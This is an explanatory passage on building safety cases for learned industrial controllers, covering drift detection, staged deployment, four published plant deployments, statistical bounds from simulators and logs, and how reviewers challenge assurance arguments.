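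A drift detector compares the model's predictions with new measurements. One standard method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, ignores small errors but adds up persistent ones. If the model of the cooling loop has a typical error of 0.5°C, the detector could calculate every hour

S_new = max(0, S_old + error/0.5°C − 0.5)

where the error is the measured temperature minus the predicted one. It raises an alarm when S exceeds 5. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, false alarms occur about once every 940 hours, or 39 days. When the equipment starts to run 0.5°C warmer than predicted, the alarm takes about ten hours on average.

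Raising the threshold from 5 to 10 reduces false alarms to about one every 16 years and doubles the delay to 20 hours. In practice, false alarms are more frequent than this because neighbouring hours tend to have similar errors. The detector also has to use prediction errors, because good control hides changes in the temperature itself.

Engineers may also want to test directly whether violations have become too common. As with repeated approval tests, an ordinary 5% test run every day would eventually give a false alarm. A sequential test avoids this by keeping a running score that starts at 1. After each shift, they multiply the score by

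probability of the outcome if the claim is false / probability of the outcome if the claim is true

Suppose the claim is one violation in 1,000 shifts, and the alternative is one in 100. A violation multiplies the score by 10, and a clean shift multiplies it by about 0.991. If the claim is true, the score's expected value stays at 1, and the probability that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The engineers can therefore check the score after every shift and reject the claim as soon as the score reaches 20. Two violations within the first six weeks would be enough to reject the claim.

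This test is slow to detect a later change. After a year without violations, the score has fallen to about two millionths, and it would take eight violations in quick succession to raise it to 20. One solution is to start a new test every month and divide the 5% error rate among the tests, which makes each one stricter.

### Detection delay and the speed of the hazard

An alarm is useful only if there is still time to act. If the candidate runs the equipment at 28°C and fouling adds 0.2°C a month, the temperature takes ten months to reach the 30°C limit, and even the slower CUSUM would give plenty of warning. But if a new production line adds 30% to the heat load and the water stays at 20°C, the equipment warms towards 30.4°C and passes the limit in a little under two hours. The hourly detector takes about that long to detect such a large change.

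A pump failure that warms the equipment by 0.5°C a minute leaves four minutes to respond. Hourly checks are too slow to help, so the safety case has to rely on the high-temperature switch. Drift detection can catch changes that take days or months, including when assumptions behind the switch, such as its expected demand rate, no longer hold.

### When the safety case should lapse

A safety case can deal with change by stating when it stops being valid. For the cooling loop, the conditions might be:

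- the heat load goes outside the range in the log
- the estimated K falls below the lowest value that the engineers tested
- someone replaces a sensor, pump or chiller
- the developers retrain the controller, or one of its parameters takes a physically impossible value
- twelve months pass without a review

Whenever one of these occurs, the existing controller takes over until an engineer reviews the evidence. The rule about impossible values would have stopped the controller in Indiana when its sunlight parameter fell below zero. Functional safety engineers already do something similar. Lundteigen describes how they analyse faults that occur in operation, then replace unreliable equipment or test it more often.

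Expiry conditions work only for things that somebody measures. They also have to be practical, because staff may start to ignore conditions that interrupt the plant every week. A new sensor might need only a calibration check, while a new feedstock could require fresh simulations and another period of supervised operation. A controller that retrains itself every day would meet an expiry condition every day, so its developers would have to freeze it or provide evidence that the retraining procedure is safe.

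After each lapse, the engineers must also decide whether the earlier event-free hours still count. If they discard those hours after every major change, and the plant has one such change a year, its record never exceeds 8,760 hours, which is too short to support a rate below about three events a year. To keep the hours, they must argue that the change doesn't affect the accident in question. That may be easy for an identical replacement pump but would be much harder for a new feedstock.

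## What plants run by learned controllers have shown

A learned controller can accumulate event-free hours only by running a plant, and it has the least evidence supporting it at the start. Developers therefore usually use staged deployment, handing over control in steps with a test to pass before each one.

### Handing over control in stages

| Stage | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
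| Replay on logs | Does the controller choose sensible actions in recorded situations, including past faults? | What those actions would have done |
| Running in parallel without authority | Does the software cope with live data, delays and missing readings? | How the plant responds to the controller's own choices |
| Advice to operators | What happens when people carry out the actions they accept? | What the rejected actions would have done |
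| Limited authority | Does control work without a person, on part of the plant or within narrow limits? | Whether the rest of the plant was compensating |
| Full authority | How does the plant perform through seasons, maintenance and ordinary faults? | Events too rare to occur during the trial |

Running the candidate controller in parallel with the existing one is safe, but it tests the candidate only under conditions the existing controller creates. On the cooling loop, the existing controller might hold the equipment at 24°C while the candidate recommends warmer water every hour. Each recommendation could be reasonable at 24°C, but if the plant had followed them, the equipment would have reached 28°C. The engineers would still not know what the candidate recommends at that temperature.

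An advice trial produces the first evidence of what the controller's actions cause, but only for the advice operators accept. Suppose the controller alone would cause a violation in 50 of 1,000 shifts, and operators spot and reject the dangerous advice in 45 of them. The trial would have five violations, a tenth of the number the controller would cause alone. To use such a trial in a safety case, engineers need a record of every rejected recommendation and an estimate of what each one would have caused.

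### Advice in four coal plants

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that only recommends settings for 70 to 100 valves, dampers and other controls in a coal-fired power station. Its aim is to burn the coal more completely without increasing pollution. The team installed it in four large plants in China.

Before launch, the evidence came from one or two years of logs of operators running each plant. The researchers left out older records because the equipment had changed since. They fitted a simulator to the logs, using a neural network that followed the order of the plant's stages, from grinding the coal to burning it and raising steam. They then trained the controller on a mixture of real and simulated records. To limit the effect of simulator errors, they discarded simulated steps where a slight change in the inputs changed the prediction a lot, and they reduced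 the reward for combinations of states and actions that were rare in the log.

The simulator had a much lower prediction error than four standard forecasting methods. But as with the cooling model that ignored its actions, a low error on the log does not establish that the simulator can predict the effect of a new valve setting. In operation, the main safeguard was the operator, who saw each current setting displayed above the recommended one and decided whether to change it.

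The live tests lasted between one and about two hours. In the six that Zhan and colleagues report in detail, combustion efficiency peaked at 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points above its starting value within about an hour. Comparing the peak with the starting value exaggerates the improvement if the readings fluctuate. With random fluctuations of typically 0.2 points, for example, the highest of 60 independent readings would be nearly 0.5 points above the average even without any improvement. Other measurements suggest that some of the gain was real. In one test the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7°C to 128.1°C, and in another the unburnt carbon in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%.

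However, there was no comparison period in which operators adjusted the plant just as attentively without the advice. The paper reports safe operation at all four plants, but a few hours with an operator approving every change are very weak evidence about what the controller would do alone.

### From four cooling units to a whole server room

A later project with the same lead researcher let the controller operate the equipment directly. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the controller ran the fans and cold-water valves of the cooling units in two server rooms, which run a large video-sharing website in China.

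The developers had 20 months of logs for one room and 15 for the other, and used no simulator. Before going live, they chose the best controllers by off-policy evaluation and by inspecting the actions each one proposed. The developers of the other three projects in this section do not report using off-policy evaluation to decide what to deploy. The paper does not compare the off-policy estimates with the results on the plant, which could have been a valuable test of the method.

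To limit the risk, the data centre's operator let the team control four units in each room at first, then six, and finally all ten or eleven. In the early stages, conventional controllers on the other units could compensate for a mistake. This protected the servers, but it means the early results come from both kinds of controller working together. The software also averaged each command with the previous four. Because commands were sent every five minutes, a sudden change took 20 minutes to have its full effect, which reduces the immediate impact of a bad decision but also delays a good one in an emergency.

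Zhan and colleagues report energy savings of 14% to 21%. They calculated these from the ratio of the cooling units' energy use to the servers':

saving = 1 − (ratio under the learned controller / ratio under the conventional one)

In the first room, the ratio fell from 4.32% to 3.40%, a saving of 21%. The units' average power fell from about 24 kW to just under 20 kW, while the servers used over 550 kW, so the saving was less than 1% of the room's total electricity use.

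The calculation also leaves out the energy used by the chillers that supply the cold water. The learned controller tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly more, which could shift some of the work to the chillers. The researchers checked for this around the time of the handover and found that the water temperature and pump speed hardly changed.

The timing of the tests is a bigger weakness, because the savings of 20% and 21% compare periods in late October and November with two days of conventional control in early May. But the cooling ratio also fell visibly when the learned controller took over in the autumn, so the season is unlikely to explain the whole difference. In a longer test, the learned controller ran four units for two weeks in June, and the conventional controllers ran them for the next two weeks. The learned controller used less energy at every level of server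 load, and both kinds of controller kept the air supplied to the servers below the 25°C limit.

The team reports more than 2,000 hours of operation without breaking a safety limit. If the same controller had been used in the same way for all those hours, the rule of three would support a rate below about one violation every four weeks.

The most useful safety results came from a small test room the researchers built with 22 servers and one cooling unit. They ran their own controller and six alternatives there for six hours at each of three server loads, with a stricter limit of 22°C. Two of the alternatives, both learned controllers, saved energy but let the air get too warm. One of them used conservative Q-learning, a standard method designed to avoid overestimating the value of actions that are rare in the log. Cautious training on historical data was therefore not enough to keep a real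 room within its limits, even under ordinary conditions. It would be useful to know whether off-policy evaluation had predicted which controllers would fail.

### A distillation column under full control

The most complete example of staged deployment is at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Nearly all the published information about it comes from the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, which was part of JSR until April 2022, and from Yokogawa, which supplied the controller and now sells the technology. Their results are best read as company claims.

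The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Conventional controllers couldn't keep its liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

The companies trained the controller in a simulator. Yokogawa (2022) said the simulator's model came from the plant's design information. But according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 Control Global article in coverage sponsored by Yokogawa, the team built the simulator from actual plant data. The team may have used both. The source matters because a model based on design information can cover conditions missing from the log, but may describe a cleaner, newer column than the real one.

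Engineers then compared the controller's choices with past records and live data, and checked how it would have responded to past problems. If they could not explain its behaviour, or the energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training it. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted.

The controller moved the valves directly only after that, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Fixed rules limited its commands, and operators could return to conventional control at any time. The plant's alarms stayed active, as did its interlocks, which block actions unless certain conditions are met. The companies report that the controller ran for all 840 hours with no manual takeover and no product that failed its specification.

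The absence of takeovers is weaker evidence than it seems, because operators may want to intervene without doing so. In Yokogawa's undated customer story *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that several operators phoned during the trial to ask whether they could stop the controller, which was moving the valves in ways they had not considered. Their worries may have been unfounded, but operators should be able to stop a controller without asking first.

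The field test continued for the rest of the year after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) announced in March 2023 that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller, which had kept the column stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C and had used 40% less steam than manual control. According to a footnote, the 40% refers to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so it isn't a saving for the whole plant. In 2026, Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the controller had been in use for more than four years without model-related problems.

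Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the same controller was used throughout. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after modifications during the shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. The customer story describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022. If the second account is right, the 840 hours came from an earlier version, and a safety case could use them as evidence only with an argument that the changes did not matter.

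### Alternating days in two commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues, from Google, DeepMind and the building-systems company Trane, ran the best-designed live comparison of the four. It covered two cooling plants, one serving several buildings on a university campus and the other serving a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

The researchers had less than a year of logs from a controller with fixed rules, and no simulator. Their early models had not used the actions in their predictions, so they tested whether each new model had learned what the actions do. In one test, they took a recorded situation with two chillers running, changed only the number of chillers to one, and compared the change in predicted energy use with what they expected based on the records and input from engineers. They generated many tests from a few dozen such relationships. The average error across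 these tests became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a model.

This is a better test than prediction error on the log, and the researchers sometimes accepted a larger prediction error to do well on it. But it covers only relationships that engineers already know, and some of the expected answers came from the same logs. The team eventually trained only on data from the learned controller, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much.

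The learned controller decided most settings, but hand-written rules chose how many chillers to run, because turning one off committed the plant to that choice for two hours and the model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The building's management system checked every command, and control returned automatically to the old program if the learned controller broke a limit by more than the allowed margin or found no permitted action. Google or Trane could also switch the learned controller off, and a person at Trane had to switch it back on.

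The researchers compared the two controllers by alternating them daily for three months at each site. Changes in the weather distort this comparison much less than a before-and-after test. If autumn weather reduces energy use by 0.5% a day, and the old controller runs for two weeks followed by the new one for two weeks, the new one will appear to save 7% even if both are equally efficient. With daily alternation, the error is only about 0.5%.

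Luo and colleagues also left out the first two hours after each handover, when the plant was still affected by the previous controller. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences:

average saving = sum of (share of time in each group × saving in that group)

The savings were about 9% at one site and 13% at the other, even though engineers had tuned the old controllers beforehand. Savings were larger in cool weather and at low load, so the average depends on the season. For example, a controller that saves 15% in cool hours and 3% in hot ones would average 11% over a trial with two-thirds cool hours, but only about 5% over a summer with one-fifth cool hours. The trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, so savings over a full year could differ.

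This design has two disadvantages as a safety test. A handover can leave a controller in conditions it would not have created itself, so violations in the first two hours should count even if energy use does not. Alternation can also hide slow damage. If the learned controller wears out a compressor, the old controller will use the same worn compressor the next day, and the comparison will show little difference.

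### Limits that the controller could not guarantee

Luo and colleagues could guarantee the limits on actions, because the program discards any action that breaks one. The limits on measurements concern what the plant will do next, such as how warm the water will get. For each possible action, ten neural networks predict the measurement, and the program keeps the action only if

average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions ≤ limit

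For a lower limit, the signs are reversed. The standard deviation adds a margin when the networks disagree, but the plant stays within its limits only if the predictions are accurate enough. The researchers say it was impossible to guarantee limits on future measurements, partly because of random influences like the weather.

In the test, the learned controller met the limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. However, during the work the researchers relaxed some limits that were too strict, so the number of violations depends partly on when they made those changes.

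The paper shows that the automatic return to the old controller was needed in practice. The team sometimes discovered faulty data only when they noticed that the learned controller had lost control of the plant. The paper does not report how many times this happened, although that number would be close to a demand rate and more useful for a safety case than the energy savings.

The controller successfully learned to compensate for a mismatch between two sensors, but correcting that mismatch could cause it to violate a temperature limit. A sensor in one chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced a supply reading of exactly 45°F. If a technician then corrected either sensor during routine maintenance so that the two agreed, the same setting would produce a supply reading of 47°F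 until the controller adapted. A log recorded before the correction would not show this violation.

### Predictions and outcomes

Developers can test an evaluation method by publishing its prediction before launch and comparing it with the result. None of the four projects reports such a comparison for energy savings or violations. Ullah and colleagues found a similar gap in data-centre research, where studies rarely connect the accuracy of a model's predictions with the energy it actually saves.

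The four projects therefore show that developers can use logs and simulators to build controllers that work, but not that logs and simulators can predict whether a controller will be safe. The controller in the coal plants, for example, might have performed well because the simulator was accurate, or because experienced operators ignored its worst suggestions.

Comparing a model's predictions with later measurements would often take little work. Luo and colleagues' program predicted the next 15 minutes every time it chose an action. At one decision every five minutes on alternate days, three months would produce about 13,000 predictions under the learned controller's own actions. Engineers could check how often the measurements exceeded the predicted values, especially near the limits. This would show whether the model remained accurate in the conditions the learned controller created, but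 it would not test predictions of rare accidents.

The predictions should also include some that could turn out to be wrong. "Energy use will fall" is a weak test if almost any sensible change would reduce it. "The equipment will spend 5% of its time above 27°C and never pass 28°C" is more useful because a month of operation could easily disprove it.

### Why successes are easier to find

Companies have good reasons to announce trials that save energy and to keep quiet about those they abandon. Suppose trials of learned controllers save 5% on average, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and companies publish only those that save more than 10%. They would publish about one trial in five, with an average saving of around 13%. Readers could then overestimate the typical saving even if every published figure were accurate.

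The effect on safety evidence could be worse, because a trial that damages equipment may lead to an insurance claim or a legal dispute instead of a paper. Even if companies had published every trial, four successes in four trials would be compatible with serious problems in half of all future trials.

The people reporting the results also often benefit from them. Yokogawa sells its controller. Four of the researchers on the data-centre paper worked for Global Data Solutions, which helped fund the study, and Zhan and colleagues are building a start-up in industrial AI. These interests don't make the results false, but outsiders would find them more convincing if they could examine the data. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics objected to Google's 2016 claim of a 40% reduction in cooling energy because it had not been peer reviewed and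 others could not reproduce it.

Su and colleagues list other deployments, including a gas-turbine controller that Siemens Energy developed with DEWA, Dubai's electricity and water utility, and a system for cooling telecommunications sites run by the Canadian company TELUS. A longer list shows that more companies are willing to use such controllers, but it is still biased if it leaves out failed trials. Companies could reduce the bias by registering each trial before it starts, with its planned length and the measurements they intend to report, as medical researchers do.

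The plants are not a random sample either. ENEOS Materials chose a process with useful data and a clear control problem. Trane and the building managers cleaned up data and adjusted equipment before their trials. Such preparation is sensible, but the results may not apply to a poorly maintained plant with unreliable sensors.

### Who gets the credit for a clean record?

All four plants kept people or conventional safeguards in place. If a learned controller proposes a dangerous setpoint every month and the building's management system blocks it each time, the accident record will be the same as if the controller had never proposed one. A clean record is therefore evidence that the whole system worked, and the controller may have contributed very little to it.

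The extra attention a controller gets during a trial makes this harder to work out. Yokogawa's engineers commented on the column's data daily, and Luo and colleagues regularly compared the learned controller's decisions with the old one's. A few years later, people may check the same controller's decisions only when an alarm sounds.

Engineers can separate the learned controller's contribution to safety from that of its safeguards by recording every intervention, including commands that the limits changed, advice that operators rejected, returns to the old controller, alarms and trips. They should record the same events under the old controller, preferably on alternating days. If the limits block 40 commands per 1,000 hours under the learned controller and four under the old one, the learned controller relies on them ten times as often, even if neither controller has had an accident.

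## A safety case worked through for one plant

A clean record is evidence about a whole system, so a safety case has to cover the protection and the monitoring as well as the controller. For the cooling loop, call it an unprotected violation when the equipment exceeds 30°C and the high-temperature switch fails to cut the power. The top claim might be that, over the next twelve months, unprotected violations will happen at an average rate of less than one in four years, provided that:

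- the heat load and outdoor temperature stay within the ranges in the log
- the installed controller is the version that the engineers tested
- the candidate raises the setpoint for one hour in each six-hour shift and leaves it at "usual" for the other five, with the building's management system blocking anything else

The last condition reduces the energy saving but keeps the candidate close to what the log contains. The existing controller is the one from the first worked example, which raised the setpoint at random in 5% of hours.

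### Supporting claims and their evidence

Engineers usually draw this kind of argument as a tree. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the top claim is a goal. Strategies divide it into smaller goals until each one rests directly on evidence, and notes record the context, assumptions and justifications. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, argue that each step should be deductive, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. This often requires an extra claim that the smaller claims cover every case. For example, showing that the loop stays safe when a pump fails or a filter blocks proves that it is safe only if those are the only hazards.

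The safety case for the cooling loop needs four supporting claims. The one about the controller is that violations occur in fewer than 1% of simulated shifts. In 299 randomly sampled simulated shifts, there were no violations, which supports the 1% limit at 95% confidence.

The claim about the simulator is that the plant's violation probability is at most 0.006 higher than the simulated one. To test this, the engineers fit the simulator to one set of records, then predict a range for the peak temperature in every hour of another 22 months. An hour is a miss if the measured peak falls outside the range. (A simulated shift then has to count as a violation if any temperature in its range exceeds 30°C.) Those months contain about 800 raised hours and 14,450 usual ones. If none is a miss, the chance of a miss is below 0.46% in a raised hour and 0.026% in a usual one, each at 97.5% confidence.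 A shift has one raised hour and five usual ones, so the chance of a miss during a shift is below

0.46% + 5 × 0.026% ≈ 0.59%

or about 0.006, at 95% confidence.

The claim about the protection is that the switch fails on no more than one in 100 demands. The evidence is the switch's maintenance history, its annual tests and a wiring diagram showing that it has its own sensor.

The monitoring has to return control to the existing controller when the plant leaves the conditions in the top claim. The engineers can test this by adding 0.5°C to the temperature readings and checking that the drift alarm sounds and the existing controller takes over.

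### Combining the figures

The simulated probability and the simulator's error add up:

- violation probability per shift < 0.01 + 0.006 = 0.016
- violations a year < 1,460 × 0.016 ≈ 23
- unprotected violations a year < 23 × 0.01 ≈ 0.23

The procedure behind each of the first two figures has a 5% chance of giving a wrong bound. The chance that at least one bound is wrong is highest, at 10%, if the two errors never coincide, so the 1.6% holds with at least 90% confidence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, call this the "sum of doubts" method. Sangeerth and colleagues combine the two error probabilities in their simulator-gap estimates in the same way. Assuming that the errors are independent would raise the confidence only to 90.25% (0.95²).

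The simulator makes better use of the log than reweighting whole shifts does. The same 22 months contain about 79 shifts that match the candidate's actions. If all of them were clean, they would give a bound of 2.9% at 90% confidence. The simulator's bound is lower because it uses every hour with a raised setpoint, but it relies on the simulator's equations to join those hours into shifts.

The result is still modest. The original safety claim allowed one violation in 1,000 shifts, or about 1.5 a year, and this evidence can't rule out 23 a year. The figure of 0.23 unprotected violations a year, or about one every four years, just meets the new claim. But it would miss even the weakest IEC 61508 target for functions that operate continuously, which is about one dangerous failure every 11 years.

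The estimate of 0.23 unprotected violations a year also depends on how the switch fails. Suppose, as before, that the switch has a 2% chance each year of developing a hidden fault. Each fault would allow about 12 violations on average before the annual test found it, which gives 0.02 × 12, or roughly 0.23 a year. If someone repairs the switch after the first unprotected violation, the average falls to about 0.02 a year. But if one violation in ten comes from a stuck sensor that the controller and the switch share, the average rises to about 2.5 a year.

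### What each figure assumes

| Assumption | Where it enters | How engineers check it | Finding that would defeat it | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simulated shifts represent the coming year | The 1% | Compare simulated heat loads and fault rates with recent records | High loads are more common on the plant | Engineers repeat the simulations with the new frequencies |
| The log covers every condition in the claim | The 0.006 | Count raised hours separately for hot weather, high load and each pump out of service | A condition has too few records, or a miss | They remove that condition from the claim |
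| The log shows what the setpoint causes | The 0.006 | Look for manual overrides and run planned step tests | Operators changed setpoints for unrecorded reasons | They replace the affected hours with step tests |
| Hours in the log are independent | The confidence in the 0.006 | See whether prediction errors persist for days | Errors come in clusters | They count each cluster as one observation |
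| The plant still behaves as it did in the log | The 0.006 | Run the drift detector and keep estimating the heat-transfer coefficient K | The alarm sounds, or K leaves the tested range | The existing controller takes over until a review |
| The tested controller is the one running | The 1% | Compare the installed software with the approved copy | Someone has retrained it or changed a setting | The existing controller takes over and the tests start again |
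| The switch fails once in 100 demands, whatever caused the demand | The 0.23 | Warm the sensor, and trace its wiring and calibration | The switch fails a test or shares a part with the controller | The equipment stops until engineers fix the fault |
| Overheating is the only serious hazard | The top claim | Ask outside engineers to analyse the hazards | The candidate can cause harm below 30°C, for example by condensation | Engineers add a limit and a claim for that hazard |

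The 90% confidence holds only if all eight of these are true. If the engineers were 98% sure of each one, the 2% doubts would add up to 16%. Adding the 10% doubt from the statistics would leave 74% confidence in the result. Barrett and colleagues found the same problem in part of a safety case about whether a large AI model could help people carry out cyberattacks. That part had seven components, and reaching 95% confidence overall required 99.3% confidence in each.

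Coverage may be the hardest assumption to check. Akella and colleagues expect much of the future work to go into finding ways to draw representative samples for systems other than their robots.

### Which evidence would improve the result most

| Added evidence | Extra effort | Violations a year | Unprotected violations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 23 | 0.23 |
| 2,995 clean simulated shifts instead of 299 | About 45 minutes of computing | 10 | 0.10 |
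| 44 months of records without a miss instead of 22 | 22 months | 19 | 0.19 |
| Testing the switch monthly instead of annually | 11 short tests a year | 23 | 0.02 |

All the figures are upper bounds. Testing the switch more often reduces unprotected violations the most, if the switch's failures are hidden faults that the test can detect. More simulation is the cheapest way to reduce the bound on violations, but it can't remove the simulator's error, which alone adds nearly nine violations a year to the bound.

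Running the candidate on the plant would eventually provide better evidence than the simulator. After 500 live shifts (about four months) without a violation, the probability of a violation per shift is below 0.6% at 95% confidence, for the conditions in those months. The simulator is therefore mainly useful for justifying the start of a live trial.

Engineers can also combine live and simulated tests. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, repeated each real test of a robot in simulation and used the differences to correct a much larger set of simulated tests:

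estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score)

This method needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials to reach similarly tight bounds, though in one case the simulator was too inaccurate to help. The method would help very little with rare violations. If neither the plant nor the simulator has a violation in any of the paired shifts, the estimated correction is zero, but its uncertainty is as large as it would be with the live shifts alone.

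One of their rules of thumb is still useful for the cooling loop. They assign about 90% of the permitted error probability to the difference between real and simulated results, because simulated tests are easier to run than real ones. If the engineers allow a 9% chance of error for the simulator claim and 1% for the simulated shifts, they need 459 simulated shifts instead of 299, but over three months less of the log. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) extends the approach to bounds that remain valid however often engineers check them as tests accumulate, though its demonstrations use synthetic examples.

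### A published case for a digital twin of UK airspace

Project Bluebird, a partnership between the air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has built a digital twin of the airspace over England and Wales that the London control centre manages. Researchers use it to train and test AI agents that direct aircraft. The twin simulates air traffic rather than an industrial plant, but *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out much of the argument that a plant's simulator would need.

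The top claim is that the twin "has sufficient accuracy and fidelity for its intended uses". The safety case uses four strategies to divide this into 11 main claims about the data pipeline, the virtual airspace, the prediction of aircraft paths and the connection to the AI agents. Each strategy depends on the one before. For example, the team first checks how accurately the twin replays recorded flights, then compares its predictions with the replays to separate prediction errors from errors in representing the data. A plant's engineers could similarly check the historian's readings before attributing a wrong prediction to the simulator.

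*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the evidence. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the average error of the twin's predictor was 27% lower than the industry-standard model's for airspeed and 44% lower for rate of descent. The predictor's training data came from July to September 2019 and the test flights from one week in July 2019, so the comparison doesn't show how well it handles later changes. The twin also reproduced 31 exercises for trainee controllers. Its average errors in each exercise were well below the thresholds that instructors suggested, 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally, but individual aircraft could still have had large errors.

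The twin also has to reproduce how much flights vary. The researchers checked this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For the time a 737-800 takes to complete its descent, the distance was 0.158. So at some time after the descent begins, the twin's probability that the aircraft has finished descending is wrong by about 16 percentage points. The cooling loop's safety case allows an error of only 0.6 points at 30°C. The largest gap is often near the middle of a distribution, so the twin may be more accurate for rare events, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance doesn't measure accuracy there separately.

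Keane and colleagues set no pass mark for these distances. They start by judging whether the distributions look similar and whether later versions do better. This is reasonable for research, but without a pass mark no result can refute the claim. They say they don't yet claim the twin is assured, and describe the case as a map of the evidence they still have to produce.

Keane and colleagues' case covers the accuracy and fidelity of the twin but not the safety of the AI agents. They assume that each can have its own assurance case, but warn that the twin and the agents may interact in ways that one would not predict from either case. The twin may be accurate on recorded flights but not on the traffic that an agent creates. It also treats an instruction to fly at or above a certain speed as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed, so an agent trained on it could learn to rely on more precise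 speeds than real pilots would fly.

The agents have a separate examination based on the one for human trainees. Assessors rated one agent, which follows hand-written rules, unsatisfactory in all four skills in January 2025 and satisfactory in three of the four that August. Each agent had three 30-minute runs per round, which is far too little time to bound how often a rare collision risk would arise.

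### Methods for learned components and simulators

Engineers can draw a safety argument in GSN, but they still have to decide what evidence a learned controller needs. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides ready-made argument patterns and a process for producing that evidence. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the process to controllers that learn by trial and error. The six stages of the process cover the scope, the safety requirements, the data, training, verification and deployment.

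Ordinary machine learning starts from a dataset that people can inspect, but a reinforcement learner generates its data as it acts. Imrie and colleagues therefore replace the dataset with plans for training, internal testing and verification. A training simulator has to behave like the real system, cover the controller's operating conditions, and supply inputs like those from the real sensors. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers so that they can't tune the controller to pass.

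Imrie and colleagues' worked example shows why this separation is useful. A simulated delivery vehicle had to reach its destination in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. In 1,000 tests with random starting positions, the developers recorded a success rate of 60.2%, an average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones and collisions in about 7.6% of missions. The verification team got similar results from its own random tests, then ran 250 more with the vehicle starting close to the obstacle. In those, the success rate fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps. The vehicle therefore failed both requirements, and Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the planning stage.

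The developers' results were also weaker than they looked. A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 tests is compatible with a true rate of about 58%, and an average of 15.9 steps doesn't show that every mission took fewer than 20 steps. The example treats the simulator as a perfect copy of the vehicle, so it doesn't show how to measure a simulator's error. For the cooling loop, a verification team could start simulated shifts at 29°C with a dirty heat exchanger, without telling the developers beforehand.

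Under V&V 40, a simulation-credibility standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote for medical devices, a simulator needs more evidence when a decision relies more heavily on it and when a wrong decision could do more harm. By that reasoning, the cooling simulator needs less evidence if engineers use it to choose a candidate for an advice trial, where operators check every setpoint, than if they use it to justify full control. V&V 40 does not set an acceptable numerical error for a cooling plant. In air traffic management, Pepper and colleagues found no detailed published standards for digital twins or machine-learned models.

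### Arguing against the case

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports that they tend to favour evidence for what they already believe, and that this confirmation bias has contributed to severe accidents. A tidy tree of claims can make the problem worse if it makes a weak argument look rigorous.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure they discuss is

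weight = [P(evidence if true) − P(evidence if false)] / [P(evidence if true) + P(evidence if false)]

Suppose the claim is that the cooling simulator is accurate above 26°C, and the evidence is that it fits a log that never goes above 25°C. An accurate simulator might fit that log with probability 0.95 and an inaccurate one with probability 0.90, so the fit has a weight of only 0.03. Passing a cautious live test at 27°C, which an inaccurate simulator would do with probability 0.10, has a weight of 0.81. Bloomfield and Rushby generally advise against relying on exact numbers here, but even a rough comparison would keep the engineers from treating the two results as equally good evidence.

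They also recommend recording every serious objection, or "defeater", with the response to it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes objections that contradict a claim from those that undermine the evidence for it. A maintenance report that the equipment once reached 31°C without tripping the switch would contradict the claim about the protection. Discovering that the historian stored hourly average temperatures would undermine the evidence for the simulator claim, because the test needed hourly peaks. The simulator might still be accurate, but the 0.006, and the 23 and 0.23 that depend on it, would have no support until the engineers repeated the test.

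Recording objections doesn't guarantee that anyone will look hard for them. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that confirmation bias and differences in reviewers' expertise can affect this search too, and make it superficial. In *Defeater Cards* (2026), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues find that current records of objections are inconsistent and hard to review, and propose a standard form.

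Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of criticism, by the team itself, by colleagues who didn't work on the case, and by outsiders. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. They compare the team and its critics to opposing lawyers, whose biases largely cancel out. However, the biases are unlikely to cancel out if the developers have worked on the case for a year and the reviewer has two days, or if the developers choose and pay the reviewer. Bloomfield and Rushby add that outside reviewers usually arrive late, when changing the design is expensive. For the cooling loop, the reviewers should see the test plan before anyone analyses the 22 months of records, and have the authority to keep the candidate off the plant until the engineers have answered their objections.
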